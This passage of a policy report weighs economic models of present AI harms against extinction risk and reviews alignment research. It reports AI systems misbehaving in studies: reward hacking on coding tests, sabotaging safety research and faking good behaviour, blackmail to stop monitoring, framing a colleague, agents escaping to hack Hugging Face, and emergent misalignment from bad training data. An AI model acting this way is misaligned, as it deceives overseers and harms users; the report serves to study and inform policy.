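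One reason for this odd answer is that the value of a statistical life holds only for small risks, and it could be either too low or too high for certain death. Martin and Pindyck write that people might pay much more than this value to escape certain death. But they also cite an estimate by Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour that people would pay only $447,000, compared with $8.4 million for the statistical life, because no one can pay more than they have. The other reason is that the dead in the model keep some utility because their wealth passes to their children or to other people, whereas extinction would leave no heirs.

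### Nobody dies twice

Health economists have a better starting point. A person can die only once, so protection against one disease is worth more to someone who is unlikely to die soon of something else. *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) concluded that evaluators underestimate the value of a programme against one disease if they count only deaths from that disease. A child who is safe from measles has more to gain from clean water, so the parents have more reason to provide it.

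The evidence for this comes from the United Nations' Expanded Program on Immunization. In an earlier version of the work, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (1997), Dow, Philipson and colleagues report that the programme also affected causes of death linked to the diseases it targeted only through people's behaviour, not through biology. That supports the idea for families looking after their own health. Governments may not respond the same way to threats to everyone, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on whether they do.

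Suppose that people get a benefit of u every year for as long as humanity exists, and nothing afterwards. Two dangers of extinction have hazards λ₁ and λ₂. The chance that humanity is still there after t years is e^(−(λ₁+λ₂)t), and time preference shrinks the benefit in that year by e^(−ρt). Adding up all future years gives

V = u/(ρ + λ₁ + λ₂)

If all three rates are 1%, the future is worth u/0.03, or 33.3u. Removing one hazard raises this to u/0.02, or 50u, a gain of 16.7u. Removing the other as well raises it to u/0.01, or 100u, a gain of 50u, which is three times the gain from removing the first.

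The previous section's example had two dangers that each arrive once a century and halve consumption, with η = 2 and both growth and ρ at 2%. The two examples use different units, so the values in this table can be compared only within a column.

| | Two dangers that halve consumption | Two dangers of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare with both dangers | −50 | 33.3u |
| Welfare with one removed | −33.3 | 50u |
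| Welfare with both removed | −25 | 100u |
| Gain from removing one | 16.7 | 16.7u |
| Further gain from removing the other | 8.3 | 50u |

Efforts against survivable dangers are substitutes here because people who avoid one catastrophe are richer and can bear another more easily. Efforts against extinction are complements because people who avoid one extinction threat have more years to lose to another.

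The two efforts are also complements if only one of the dangers could cause extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that utility is 8 − 1/consumption, so that a year of life at today's consumption of 1 is worth seven years' consumption. One danger halves consumption once a century, as before, and the other has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. Removing the first danger raises welfare by 5 units if the extinction risk remains, and by 8.3 units, or two-thirds more, if that risk has been removed.

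The effect in the other direction is proportionally much smaller. Removing the survivable danger raises the value of removing the threat of extinction from 125 units to 128.3, an increase of less than 3%. The interaction is 3.3 units in both directions, but that is a large share of the value of preventing a recession or a pandemic and a small share of the value of preventing extinction. People who work on survivable catastrophes therefore have more reason to care about the success of people who work on extinction than the reverse.

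### Risks that come once

The gain of 50u depends on the hazards lasting forever. A constant hazard of 1% a year eventually ends humanity, so removing one of two such hazards still leaves the other to cause extinction eventually. Many people who worry about AI are instead thinking of a dangerous period that humanity either survives or doesn't.

To find the chance of surviving several one-time dangers, we multiply the chances of surviving each. If one danger has a 10% chance of ending humanity and another has a 1% chance, the chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.99, or 89.1%. Removing the 1% risk raises this to 90%, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. If the 10% risk is already gone, removing the 1% risk raises survival from 99% to 100%, a gain of 1 percentage point. The efforts are complements, but removing the larger risk increases the value of removing the smaller one by only about 11%.

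The philosopher Toby Ord worked through calculations of this kind in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival. When risks are very high, the larger of two risks can matter more than their relative sizes suggest. Suppose two independent risks are 50% and 10%, so the total risk is 55%. Removing the larger one cuts the total by 45 percentage points and removing the smaller one cuts it by 5, so the larger risk is nine times as important though only five times the size.

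Most people don't intuitively see how best to divide money among existential risks. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) asked participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among three projects, each against a different catastrophe, to maximize the chance that none of the three happened. The best plan depends on the chance of surviving each risk, s, and how much a given sum would raise that chance, a. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest s/a. As spending raises that risk's s, its ratio rises until it matches the next lowest, and from then on the money should be divided between the two.

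In an example from Elga and colleagues, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%). Across the experiments, which had 2,072 participants, people spread money too evenly and gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive, though they correctly responded to how much a project could achieve. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision makers whole budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in the total risk, instead of a list of projects to compare one by one.

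The example also shows that even when two improvements are complements, each making the other more valuable, the best use of a small sum may be to spend all of it on one risk.

For most estimates of the risks, this matters little. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed with a commenter that the effect is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%. If the chances of survival are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth 10% more than the same improvement to the second. Ord estimates the total risk by 2100 at one in six. At that level, removing every other risk would make removing the last one at most 20% more valuable. A ministry comparing projects against extinction can therefore usually add up the percentage points of risk that each one removes.

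*The Precipice* also offers a rule for dividing money among such risks. If they are equally tractable, or if nobody knows which is more so, each should get a share of the world's spending in proportion to its contribution to the total risk. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord gives no proof and that the article he seems to have taken the rule from only conjectures it. The rule does follow if every doubling of spending removes the same fraction of any risk. The last dollar spent on a risk then reduces it by an amount proportional to the size of the risk divided by the amount spent on it, and this reduction is equal across risks when spending is proportional to size. The critique's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the risks may not be equally tractable, because scientists understand how to prevent pandemics much better than they understand how to align an advanced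 AI.

### Dangers that lie further ahead

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that a higher risk of extinction can mean we should spend less on reducing it. His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives each century of human existence a value of v and a constant chance r of being the last. The future is then worth v(1 − r)/r, which is the value of four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and of 999 if it is 0.1%.

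Now suppose that we can reduce the risk in this century but in no other. Cutting it by a fraction f is worth f × v, whatever r is. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, and so is halving a 2% risk, because the world with the larger risk has much less future to save. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking one point off a 20% risk is worth a twentieth of a century, while taking one point off a 2% risk is worth half a century.

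The usual conclusion still doesn't hold if each century is better than the last by a constant amount. In that case, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century, and cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth about the same. Only a sharp fall in later risk makes a big difference. If the risk stays at 20% for a few centuries and then drops to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the high-risk period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty.

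Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of this year. The first should do everything possible to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever happens, and would do better to enjoy the time left. By the same reasoning, a high risk of extinction that nobody can reduce is a reason to spend more on present harms.

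*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering people's impatience. The chance of extinction works like a higher rate of time preference, since it makes sense to consume early if there may be no later. Having children offsets part of the effect of a person's own mortality, but not the effect of extinction. Anyone who takes the risk seriously therefore has less reason to invest in the future, including in prevention.

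Both arguments are about reducing a risk without eliminating it. In the formula V = u/(ρ + λ), with ρ at 1%, cutting a yearly hazard of 1% by 0.1 percentage points is worth 2.6u, but the same cut to a hazard of 5% is worth only 0.28u. Eliminating the hazard is worth 50u in the first case and 83u in the second. So when the risk is higher, eliminating it is worth more and a small reduction is worth less, and in practice most of what governments can fund is small reductions.

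Defenders of long-term thinking have replied that the risk may be much lower than Thorstad supposes. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, considers at least ten times too high. If we think Stern and Ng equally likely to be right, we should average the expected lengths of the future rather than the risks. A risk of 0.1% a year means an expected 1,000 years and a risk of 0.01% means 10,000, so the average is 5,500 years. That is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. This is a good reply for anyone who is unsure about the later risk, but it doesn't help someone who is confident that every century will be as dangerous as this one.

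Even a low risk of extinction adds up over a very long time. According to a summary of Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, we could lower the chance of extinction over the whole time that the Earth remains habitable by even one in a hundred million only if the risk per century were around one in a million or lower. Calculations that count all those years as a benefit of a project today therefore rely on the often unstated assumption that later generations will be almost perfectly safe.

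AI may be the exception. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the perilous time, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage every other risk. If that argument is right, the danger from AI looks short-lived.

Thorstad's argument also has much less force against a ministry that counts only people now alive, because what happens in 2300 makes no difference to them. An extinction risk of 20% per century takes about 4% off the expected remaining life of someone who would otherwise live another 40 years, so the value of getting that person safely through this decade falls by about 4%. His argument is strong against the claim he targets, that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value.

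### When safety has to be paid for

The calculations so far leave out the cost of prevention. Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment Under Competing Mortality Risks*, includes it and finds that efforts against two causes of death can be substitutes after all.

Chang begins by correcting the reasoning of Dow and colleagues. They treated each cause of death as having a fixed date, so that a person lives until the earliest one. Delaying any other cause would then achieve nothing, and people should try to make all the dates coincide. But if death comes at random, every cause matters. Suppose that one disease kills 1% of people each year and another kills 4%. If each were the only cause of death, life expectancy would be 100 years with the first and 25 years with the second. With both, it is 1/(0.01 + 0.04), or 20 years. Curing the rarer disease adds five years, whereas with fixed dates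 it would add none, and curing the more common one adds 80.

Life expectancy τ is 1/(λ₁ + λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two hazards. If spending lowers each hazard, the effect of one kind of spending on the return to the other is 2τ³λ₁′λ₂′. This is positive because both slopes, λ₁′ and λ₂′, are negative, so the two kinds of spending are complements in producing years of life. But Chang's consumer has a fixed sum of money for an entire lifetime. Paying for one kind of prevention leaves less to live on, which makes the next payment more painful and extra years less enjoyable. Extra years also add less to an already long life, since the same money has to cover them. The two kinds of prevention are complements overall only if the effect on life expectancy outweighs these effects of the fixed budget. Otherwise, a fall in the price of one can lead people to buy less of the other.

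Chang calls the condition for complements "quite feasible" and illustrates it with utility functions whose η is between 0 and 1. But the condition is stricter if the consumer is already spending the best amount on both. For two causes of death, substituting Chang's rule for that amount reduces the condition to η < 0.5, and hardly any estimate of η is that low.

This result depends heavily on the fixed lifetime sum. A society that survives for another century also produces income during that century. And a ministry that already has its $100 million doesn't reduce consumption any further by moving money between two projects against extinction. For that decision, none of Chang's reasons for expecting substitutes apply, and only the effect on survival remains.

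### Present harms beside extinction

Fraud and discrimination don't end anyone's future, so they need a separate formula. None of the papers discussed here provides one; this report derives one below by extending the equation that Jones used for extinction alone.

A planner with an income of y spends a on present harms and x on survival. Consumption today is c = y + n·a − x, where n is the effect on today's consumption of spending one more unit on present harms, after subtracting the unit itself. If a dollar spent on warning fraud victims saves $11 this year, n is 10. If a dollar spent on retraining judges to recognise faked evidence brings benefits only later, n is −1. Extinction then happens with probability q(x). If it doesn't, people enjoy a future worth V(a), which is higher if today's fixes last. The planner's welfare is

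u(y + n·a − x) + (1 − q(x))·β·V(a)

where β discounts the future. Spending one more unit on present harms changes this by

n·u′(c) + (1 − q(x))·β·V′(a)

To see how spending on survival affects that return, we differentiate again with respect to x. Consumption falls by one unit for each unit of x, which accounts for the minus sign in front of n:

cross-effect = −n·u″(c) − q′(x)·β·V′(a)

As before, a positive total means complements and a negative one means substitutes. The term with u″ is the budget effect. People who have paid for survival are poorer, so any further cost hurts them more and any immediate saving helps them more. The term with q′ is the survival effect. It is never negative, because more spending on survival lowers q and a lasting fix is worth more if people survive to benefit from it.

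| Project against present harms | n | Budget effect | Survival effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves $11 per dollar this year, nothing later | 10 | Positive | None |
| Repays its cost this year and keeps working | 0 | None | Positive |
| Costs money now, pays off only later | −1 | Negative | Positive |

Only the project in the last row can be a substitute for work on survival. To find out when it is, we can express both effects in terms of returns. Let R be the value that the last dollar of the lasting fix produces and S the value that the last dollar spent on survival produces. On Jones's baseline, the future is worth about 120 years of consumption. When the risk is small, the survival effect is then u′ × R × S/(120c), and the budget effect is −u′ × η/c. The survival effect is larger if

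R × S > 120η

At η = 2, the two efforts are complements only if the product of R and S exceeds 240. A planner who has already spent the best amount on both has an R and an S of 1, so the budget effect is 240 times as strong as the opposing effect and the efforts are clearly substitutes. Governments are probably far from spending the best amount. On Shulman and Thornley's more generous assumptions, reducing the risk of catastrophe is worth over 20 times its cost. If S is 20, a lasting fix would have to return more than $12 per dollar for the two efforts to be complements.

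A large programme to reduce extinction risk can make a lasting fix for a present harm either more or less worth funding. Suppose a country spends 1% of its consumption on survival and this halves a 10% risk of extinction (an illustrative and very optimistic figure). The chance that people will be around to benefit from the fix rises from 90% to 95%, which makes the fix 5.6% more valuable. At η = 2, giving up 1% of consumption also makes each further dollar about 2% more painful to pay. A fix that was only just worth its cost before is now clearly worth it. If the same money lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the fix becomes 0.1% more valuable but 2% more painful to pay for, so it is no longer worth its cost.

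For a ministry with $100 million, both effects are tiny. If it spends half on survival, again with a return of 20, it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 2.5 million, so a lasting fix worth $1 million becomes worth 40 cents more. Raising the $50 million from taxpayers makes the next $1 million of taxes about $5 more burdensome, but this doesn't matter if parliament has already approved the budget.

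The effect in the other direction is just as small. By the middle estimate, AI fraud in the United States costs 0.03% of consumption. If a year of life is worth seven years' consumption, ending that fraud permanently would make the future about 0.004% better and strengthen the case for preventing extinction by the same amount.

The formula assumes that work on present harms doesn't change the chance of extinction. If it did, even slightly, the effect could be much larger than any of these, because a change in that chance affects the whole value of the future, while a fix improves only part of it.

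The chance of extinction matters more for choosing among projects that address present harms. A hotline that gets a victim's money back this week is worth the same whether or not humanity survives the century. A reform whose benefits arrive in 20 years is worth about 19% less if the risk of extinction is about 1% a year, as Hubinger's estimate implies, and nobody lowers it in the meantime. Ordinary discounting at 3% a year reduces the value by about 45% over the same period, so even a very worried ministry would not need to abandon slow reforms, but it should require somewhat larger benefits from them.

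## Measures that reduce both kinds of harm

In the models so far, each project acts on one danger, but some measures act on two. For example, training a chatbot to be more honest might protect both a patient who asks about a drug and an engineer who asks whether the system has switched off its monitoring. Martin and Pindyck show how to account for such a measure, using the example of a policy that averts both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism.

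They merge the two dangers into one. In their figures, each kind of attack has a hazard of 4% a year, so the merged danger has a hazard of 8%. Half of its events are nuclear attacks, with an average loss of about 5.6% of consumption, and half are biological attacks, with an average loss of about 3%. Merging the dangers doesn't change the damage they do, so the benefit of removing both is still B₁ + B₂, but society pays for only one programme. At η = 4, for example, society should leave bioterrorism alone if averting it takes a separate programme costing 3% of consumption. But if the 3% programme against nuclear terrorism also stopped bioterrorism, it would avert the second danger at no extra cost.

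A measure that removes a fraction p₁ of one danger and p₂ of the other, at a single cost K, is worth adding if

(p₁B₁ + p₂B₂)/K > 1 + total benefit of everything else society does

In the earlier example, removing present harms was worth 3% of consumption and cost 2.5%. The measure failed to clear the hurdle, which was 1.25 because society was already removing the whole catastrophe. If the catastrophe programme can remove only nine-tenths of the danger, and the measure against present harms also removes the remaining tenth, the hurdle falls to 1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or about 1.23.

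| What the measure removes | Benefit | Benefit ÷ cost | Passes a hurdle of 1.23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms only | 0.031 | 1.21 | No |
| A tenth of the catastrophe only | 0.025 | 0.98 | No |
| Both | 0.056 | 2.18 | Yes |

Neither benefit alone justifies the cost, but together they easily do. The measure would pass even if it removed only half a percent of the catastrophe. But the extra benefit counts only if nothing else would have provided it. If the catastrophe programme was going to remove that tenth anyway, at the same cost, the ratio falls back to 1.21 and the measure fails.

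For a ministry with $100 million the hurdle is practically 1, so it can add the two benefits and compare the sum with the cost. Sponsors can easily cheat this test. If an anti-fraud programme costs $10 million and saves $8 million, its sponsors could make up the missing $2 million, at Shulman and Thornley's values, by claiming that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 320 million. No study could detect an effect that small, so the ministry should ask for a measured effect on something easier to observe, such as how often a model deceives people in tests.

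### Faults that spread

Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that present harms and extinction risk have common root causes, one of which is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. Their example is a health system meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a stand-in for need, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. Coding agents have a similar problem called reward hacking. Their training rewards them for passing tests, and some learn to pass without completing the task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how training reorganises a model's behaviour around whatever an imperfect evaluator rewards most reliably.

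However, two faults with a common cause can need different repairs. The health system needed a better measure of illness, which would not help fix a coding agent. More useful evidence comes from experiments that test whether a fault in one area spreads to others, and whether a repair does too.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice had the same effect. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. They trained copies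 of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked the copies 44 unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the correct answers didn't. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the data was subtly wrong health advice, whereas insecure code had to make up three-quarters. A company that removes bad medical advice from its training data may therefore protect patients and also reduce the risk of broad misalignment.

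Other teams have found the same effect in open models, whose inner workings anyone can study. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules, which control how fast a model changes during training, and none prevented the spread. They also found that the spread was uneven, with average harmlessness scores ranging from 73 on some questions to 99 on others.

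Some of this damage may come from further training of any kind, which can make a model lose part of its earlier safety training. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) notes that even harmless training data erodes safety a little. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from a public question site, and even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that bad advice also made a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training broadly misaligned.

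### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Many companies accidentally reward models for cheating, though few would deliberately train them on bad advice. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding exercises went on to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that a model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They then scored the models on ten measures of misalignment. In one scenario the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague to gain more influence. Misalignment rose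 at about the same point in training as cheating did, and it didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

The effect is much less consistent in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The team, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained four open models. It told the models about the possible cheats and asked them not to use them, but all four learned to cheat anyway. In the four runs the team singled out for the worst misalignment, however, the overall rate was only 4.0% to 6.4%. The largest model showed hardly any increase, and in another version of the experiment its misalignment fell.

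Some models behaved much worse than these averages suggest. One small model framed its colleague in 71% of trials, although it gave misaligned answers to only 4.4% of the general questions. Similarly, a model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

The link between everyday faults and dangerous ones is real, but it depends on the model and the training. Published studies may overstate it, since researchers are less likely to write up an experiment in which the faults didn't spread. All of these experiments also measure behaviour in tests, so although a model that frames an imaginary colleague is worrying, nobody can convert a rate of 71% into a probability of catastrophe.

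### Whether repairs spread too

Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code model a little more, this time on good examples. After 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Using the same number of examples of correct health advice instead reduced the figure to 0.5%, although health was unrelated to the original fault. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour persisted to some extent even after more training, and the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

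This shows that a repair can spread to a fault that had itself spread from elsewhere. The same repair might not work on a model that became dangerous in some other way, and Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that it would.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, provide the best evidence that good behaviour spreads in an ordinary model. They replaced 5% of the training data for an OpenAI model with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and willingness to accept correction. They compared the result with a model trained with the same amount of computing power on standard data alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines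 were statistically significant.

In another version, all the new conversations were about health. That model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects.

| Test outside health | Standard training | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% |
| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 59.5% | 66.3% |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0% | 98.3% |
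| General misalignment | 84.0% | 87.7% (could be chance) |

The transfer also worked in the other direction. A model whose new conversations excluded health and science still improved on tests of physical and mental health advice. With the full set of subjects, the score for handling users' emotional dependence rose from 82.5% to 100%. This is relevant to the chatbot injuries discussed earlier, because a ministry has little evidence about how to prevent them.

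But the health conversations, though limited to one subject, rewarded general traits, including honesty and caution about irreversible harm, that would be useful anywhere. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the conversations from all subjects but rewarded ordinary helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on any of ten tests. So a company can't expect every fix for a present harm to make its model safer in general. Correcting one hiring tool's scores, for example, doesn't reward a general trait such as honesty towards an overseer.

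One drawback was that the model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. Refusals don't explain most of the gains, because the model also did better on questions that both models answered. It may have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them, but it also beat the comparison model on 14 of 16 tests that used real users' conversations. The average gain on these tests was smaller, at 3.6 points. OpenAI tested its own method on its own models, often with its own tests, so an independent replication would be valuable.

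Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), working at two universities, found a similar effect in a much smaller model in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They began with a version of Mistral 7B that gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of harmful requests. They trained each copy of it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safe responses to one kind of request, for help with either harassment or illegal acts. Even the least successful copy gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often across all kinds of request. The copies also improved on kinds of request left out of the training data, such as spreading misinformation. This is good evidence that learning to refuse one kind of misuse helps with others, but not much evidence about loss of control, where the danger comes from what a model does without being asked.

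### Repairs that fail or backfire

Inoculation prompting is a way to keep a model that learns to cheat from becoming misaligned in other ways. During training, developers tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this setting, so it doesn't learn to associate cheating with malice. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, this kept misalignment close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat. The model still cheated, so inoculation reduces the more dangerous behaviour but still leaves customers with code that doesn't work. Jose and Stastny report that the British team found no measurable benefit on the models it tested.

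Jose and Stastny also tried to do the same thing in advance by training a model on about 56,000 invented articles that presented cheating as a useful way to find bugs. The model then defended this view even in adversarial debates, so the method passed the usual tests. Yet after the model learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the articles, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A ministry that funded the articles because of those tests would have increased misalignment.

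*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training can make an agent less safe, and cites a case involving account deletion. Most tests check whether a model complies with or refuses a request, not whether an agent stays within the authority its user gave it. The paper claims that no training can teach an agent to do this if its instructions don't specify what it may do. This is a strong argument against relying on refusals but a weaker one against safety training in general, since a company can write an agent's permissions into its instructions.

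### Looking inside models

Interpretability research could help with present harms by showing why a model treats two groups of people differently. Roytburg and Miller recommend using it for the audits that ethics researchers want. It could also help prevent a catastrophe by exposing a dangerous tendency before the model acts on it.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence for that early warning. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found one most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment in ordinary tests. It was also more active in the model that cheated on coding problems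 but passed their main test.

However, they knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. Nobody has shown that the method would reveal an unknown fault in a model that had gone through months of training.

Researchers can also use internal features to correct a model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a model on risky financial advice lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Pushing its internal activity towards honesty raised the score above its original level, to between 74.6% and 79.4% depending on the method. The same correction cut the share of misaligned answers by only about half, from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. A ministry shouldn't assume that a measure will reduce both dangers equally.

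### Testing, reporting and audits

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue that many of the rules needed against present harms are also important first steps towards regulating more advanced systems. One of their examples is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave before its release. This can reveal toxic answers, as well as how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it holds. Rules on who owns and controls AI companies can help to enforce existing law and discourage a race to release unsafe models. Tokson, Arbel and Lin add that once a law exists, legislators can amend it for new dangers instead of starting again.

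The argument is most convincing for the fixed costs of regulation. Suppose a testing laboratory costs $20 million to set up and each set of tests costs $5 million. Separate laboratories for discrimination and loss of control would cost $50 million, and a joint one would cost $30 million. But the joint laboratory would still have to run both sets of tests, because a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a range of OpenAI models on many alignment tests and found an average correlation between tests of only about 0.11. A laboratory that used only general questions would have passed the model that framed its colleague in 71% of trials.

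Tokson and colleagues see little reason to think that addressing one kind of risk will impede addressing another, though they offer arguments rather than measurements. Their view is probably too optimistic for a regulator with few expert staff, because the same people can't inspect a hiring tool and an AI agent at the same time.

**Incident reporting.** A duty to report serious failures could reduce present harms by showing which products injure people, and catastrophic risk by recording near misses. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did limited damage, but an account of how they escaped would be useful to other developers. A scheme triggered only by injury to a user would miss an agent that escapes and harms nobody, and one triggered only by loss of control would miss a chatbot that encourages self-harm as its design allows. A scheme with both triggers could serve both purposes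 and would need only one office to receive the reports. The case for it rests on this reasoning, not on any measured fall in either kind of harm.

**Outside audits.** Brauner and Chan want independent auditors to examine AI laboratories. Audits have already uncovered bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan expect them to catch systems that copy themselves or undermine human control. These two tasks require different access. An auditor can often find bias by submitting matched cases and comparing the results. To find out whether an agent evades monitoring, the auditor needs the agent's logs, the monitoring system and permission to attack both. A law that grants only the first kind of access therefore addresses only present harms.

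### Liability

Tokson and colleagues also argue that making companies pay for the harm they cause, such as self-driving car crashes, would encourage them to test new systems more carefully in general. Liability works best for present harms, where the victims can sue and the company can afford to pay. Even for these harms it is slow, as in the chatbot lawsuits described earlier.

Liability works much less well for catastrophes than for ordinary injuries because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $50 billion sells a product with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage (illustrative figures), the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay at most 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. Liability therefore gives it only a twentieth of the incentive it should have. Compulsory insurance could increase that incentive if insurers were willing to cover such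 losses. Liability gives no direct incentive to prevent extinction, since no one would be left to sue. It can still help indirectly if a company that fears lawsuits over ordinary injuries builds a testing department that also looks for worse problems.

### Measures that help only one side

Brauner and Chan concede that work on present harms "sometimes differs" from work on extinction risk. X's restriction on Grok's image tool sharply cut the share of sexualised images, but it can't have made Grok any easier to control, because such a filter blocks certain requests or pictures and leaves the model unchanged. The training in Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment did change the model, which learned to refuse, and the effect spread.

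Some measures mainly reduce one kind of harm. A fairness audit compares how a hiring tool scores equally qualified applicants, and it leads to the tool being made fairer or dropped. The audit does little about catastrophic risk, since many such tools only rank application forms and couldn't take control of anything. An emergency shutdown plan is meant for catastrophes and does nothing for a victim of fraud.

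Measures that reduce only one kind of harm can still be excellent uses of money. In the formula, p₂ is zero for such a measure, and it passes if its other benefit is large enough. A ministry that funded only measures that reduce both kinds would turn down some of its best projects.

### Safer products and faster development

Some safety work makes AI systems more capable. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment, the model with the new conversations also did better on difficult science questions (76.2% against 71.5%) and on realistic software tasks (30.5% against 23.4%). They present this as good news because improving safety didn't reduce performance. The gain also gives companies a commercial reason to adopt the method. But anyone who thinks faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely has to count part of the gain as a drawback.

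Repairing the exercises that coding agents train on raises the same problem. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes how a developer merged 305 fixes into 114 collections of training exercises while its system was learning from them. One public collection revealed the names of hidden tests, and another left the correct solution in the project's history. Closing such loopholes gives an agent fewer chances to learn to cheat, which may prevent worse behaviour, and it gives customers code that works. It probably also makes the agent a better programmer, since an agent that can't copy the answer has to solve the exercise.

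Martin and Pindyck's rule accounts for this effect if p₂ is negative. In the illustrative example, the measure against present harms that costs 2.5% of consumption is no longer worth its cost if it speeds up AI development enough to raise the hazard of the catastrophe by just over 2%, even if no other projects raise the hurdle. But if competitors would have made the same improvement a month later, only a month of acceleration should count against the measure.

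More useful products can also increase present harms. If a fix reduces the rate of harmful answers by 30% but leads people to use the chatbot 50% more, the total number of harmful answers rises by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). The ministry should therefore ask about total harm as well as the rate per conversation.

Differences in capability also make safety tests harder to interpret. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores on their own test of beneficial traits rose steadily across three generations of OpenAI models. Those models were also becoming more capable, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to safety work. Roytburg and Miller mention that critics call the use of such benchmarks as evidence of safety "safetywashing". Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared two models with equal computing power, which removes much of the problem but not all of it, because the safer model was also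 the more capable one. If a company reports only that its latest model is safer than the last one, a ministry can conclude very little from that.

### The people who would have to find them

Researchers who know both AI safety and AI ethics are the most likely to notice a measure that reduces both kinds of harm, and there seem to be few of them. Roytburg and Miller classified conference papers by their vocabulary and found that only 609 of 6,442, or 9.5%, used terms from both fields. They also found that 16.9% of pairs of authors, one from each field, could be connected through a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5% if the field labels had been assigned at random.

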